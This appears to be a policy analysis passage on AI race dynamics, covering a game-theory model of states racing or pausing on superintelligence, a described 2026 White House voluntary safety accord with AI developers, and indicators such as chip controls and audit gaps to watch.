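*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. If a racing state wins, its system causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses develops more slowly but without this risk, so a moratorium in this model is a delay for safety rather than a permanent ban.

The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be before each state pauses, with a safe win valued at 1. In this example, the leader wins 73% of the time if both sides make the same choice.

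| | Pauses if the other pauses | Pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Leader | always | 0.70 |
| Laggard | 1.57 | 3.63 |

Two evenly matched states that put the harm from a catastrophe at 1 would both pause if each trusted the other to do the same. When one has a clear lead, it pauses even without that trust, but the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. The laggard would pause only if it feared a catastrophe about twice as much as an evenly matched state would need to. Chip controls that widen America's lead could therefore make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing.

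If the loser still got half of the winner's prize, evenly matched rivals would both pause, however large or small the harm from a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cites opinion polls and the creation of safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how much military or economic advantage a government would give up.

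### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Gan sets out its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but contains no penalties.

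Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is supposed to be "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A moral obligation can matter if customers, employees or the government punish a company that breaks it, but it is much weaker than a rule with fines.

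Gan mainly objects that the accord does not limit speed. A laboratory that follows all four layers can still win business from the others by finishing earlier, so it has as much reason to hurry as before. Better safety work may even encourage speed. In Gan's model, a 25% rise in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements that Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

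This correctly describes what the accord requires, but because the laboratories in Gan's model can't react to one another, it leaves out one way audits could affect speed. An auditor who examines a company's unreleased models knows how fast the company is progressing. If the signatories later agreed on a common pace, the same auditors could check that each kept to it, which would shorten the lag that makes pacing fail.

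The accord doesn't yet do this, because it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results. Sharing the results only among competitors might raise antitrust questions. Gan already sees such questions in the regular meetings on standards. A government body could receive the results and report only whether each company was within the agreed limits.

The accord has no Chinese signatory and doesn't deal with denial. At most, it could help American companies restrain one another, but a company that fears China would still have a reason to keep racing.

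### What to watch for

The end of the trade truce on January 10, 2027 will be an early test of whether the race is moving towards denial. If China answers the November chip rule with new limits on minerals and the United States extends its controls to more goods, the race will have moved that way. If both governments extend the truce without covering the chip rule, retaliation is probably holding back new measures but not reversing old ones. The number of licences Washington grants to data centres with Chinese customers will be better evidence of the race's direction than the wording of the rule.

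The price Chinese buyers pay for smuggled or rented American chips would help measure c. A large premium over comparable Chinese chips would mean that China still depends on the chokepoint and denial still works. If the premium shrank while Chinese laboratories kept releasing strong models, substitutes would be catching up, and America would have less to gain from further controls. Import figures alone can't distinguish these cases, because imports fall both when controls work and when buyers no longer need the chips.

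The best evidence of restraint among companies would be a delay that follows a competitor's delay. If OpenAI or Google postponed a training run in response to Anthropic's six-week delay, without being legally required to, firms would be responding to one another much as they do in the pacing equilibrium. If they used the six weeks to gain customers instead, Anthropic's restraint would have changed little.

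Another useful measure is the gap between what companies have built and what outsiders know about it. Evaluators could publish how many months companies had used each leading model internally before outside testing began. A shrinking gap would make an agreement on pace easier to keep. If the gap grew and companies blamed foreign rivals, that would be a sign that fear of copying and sabotage was already making restraint harder.
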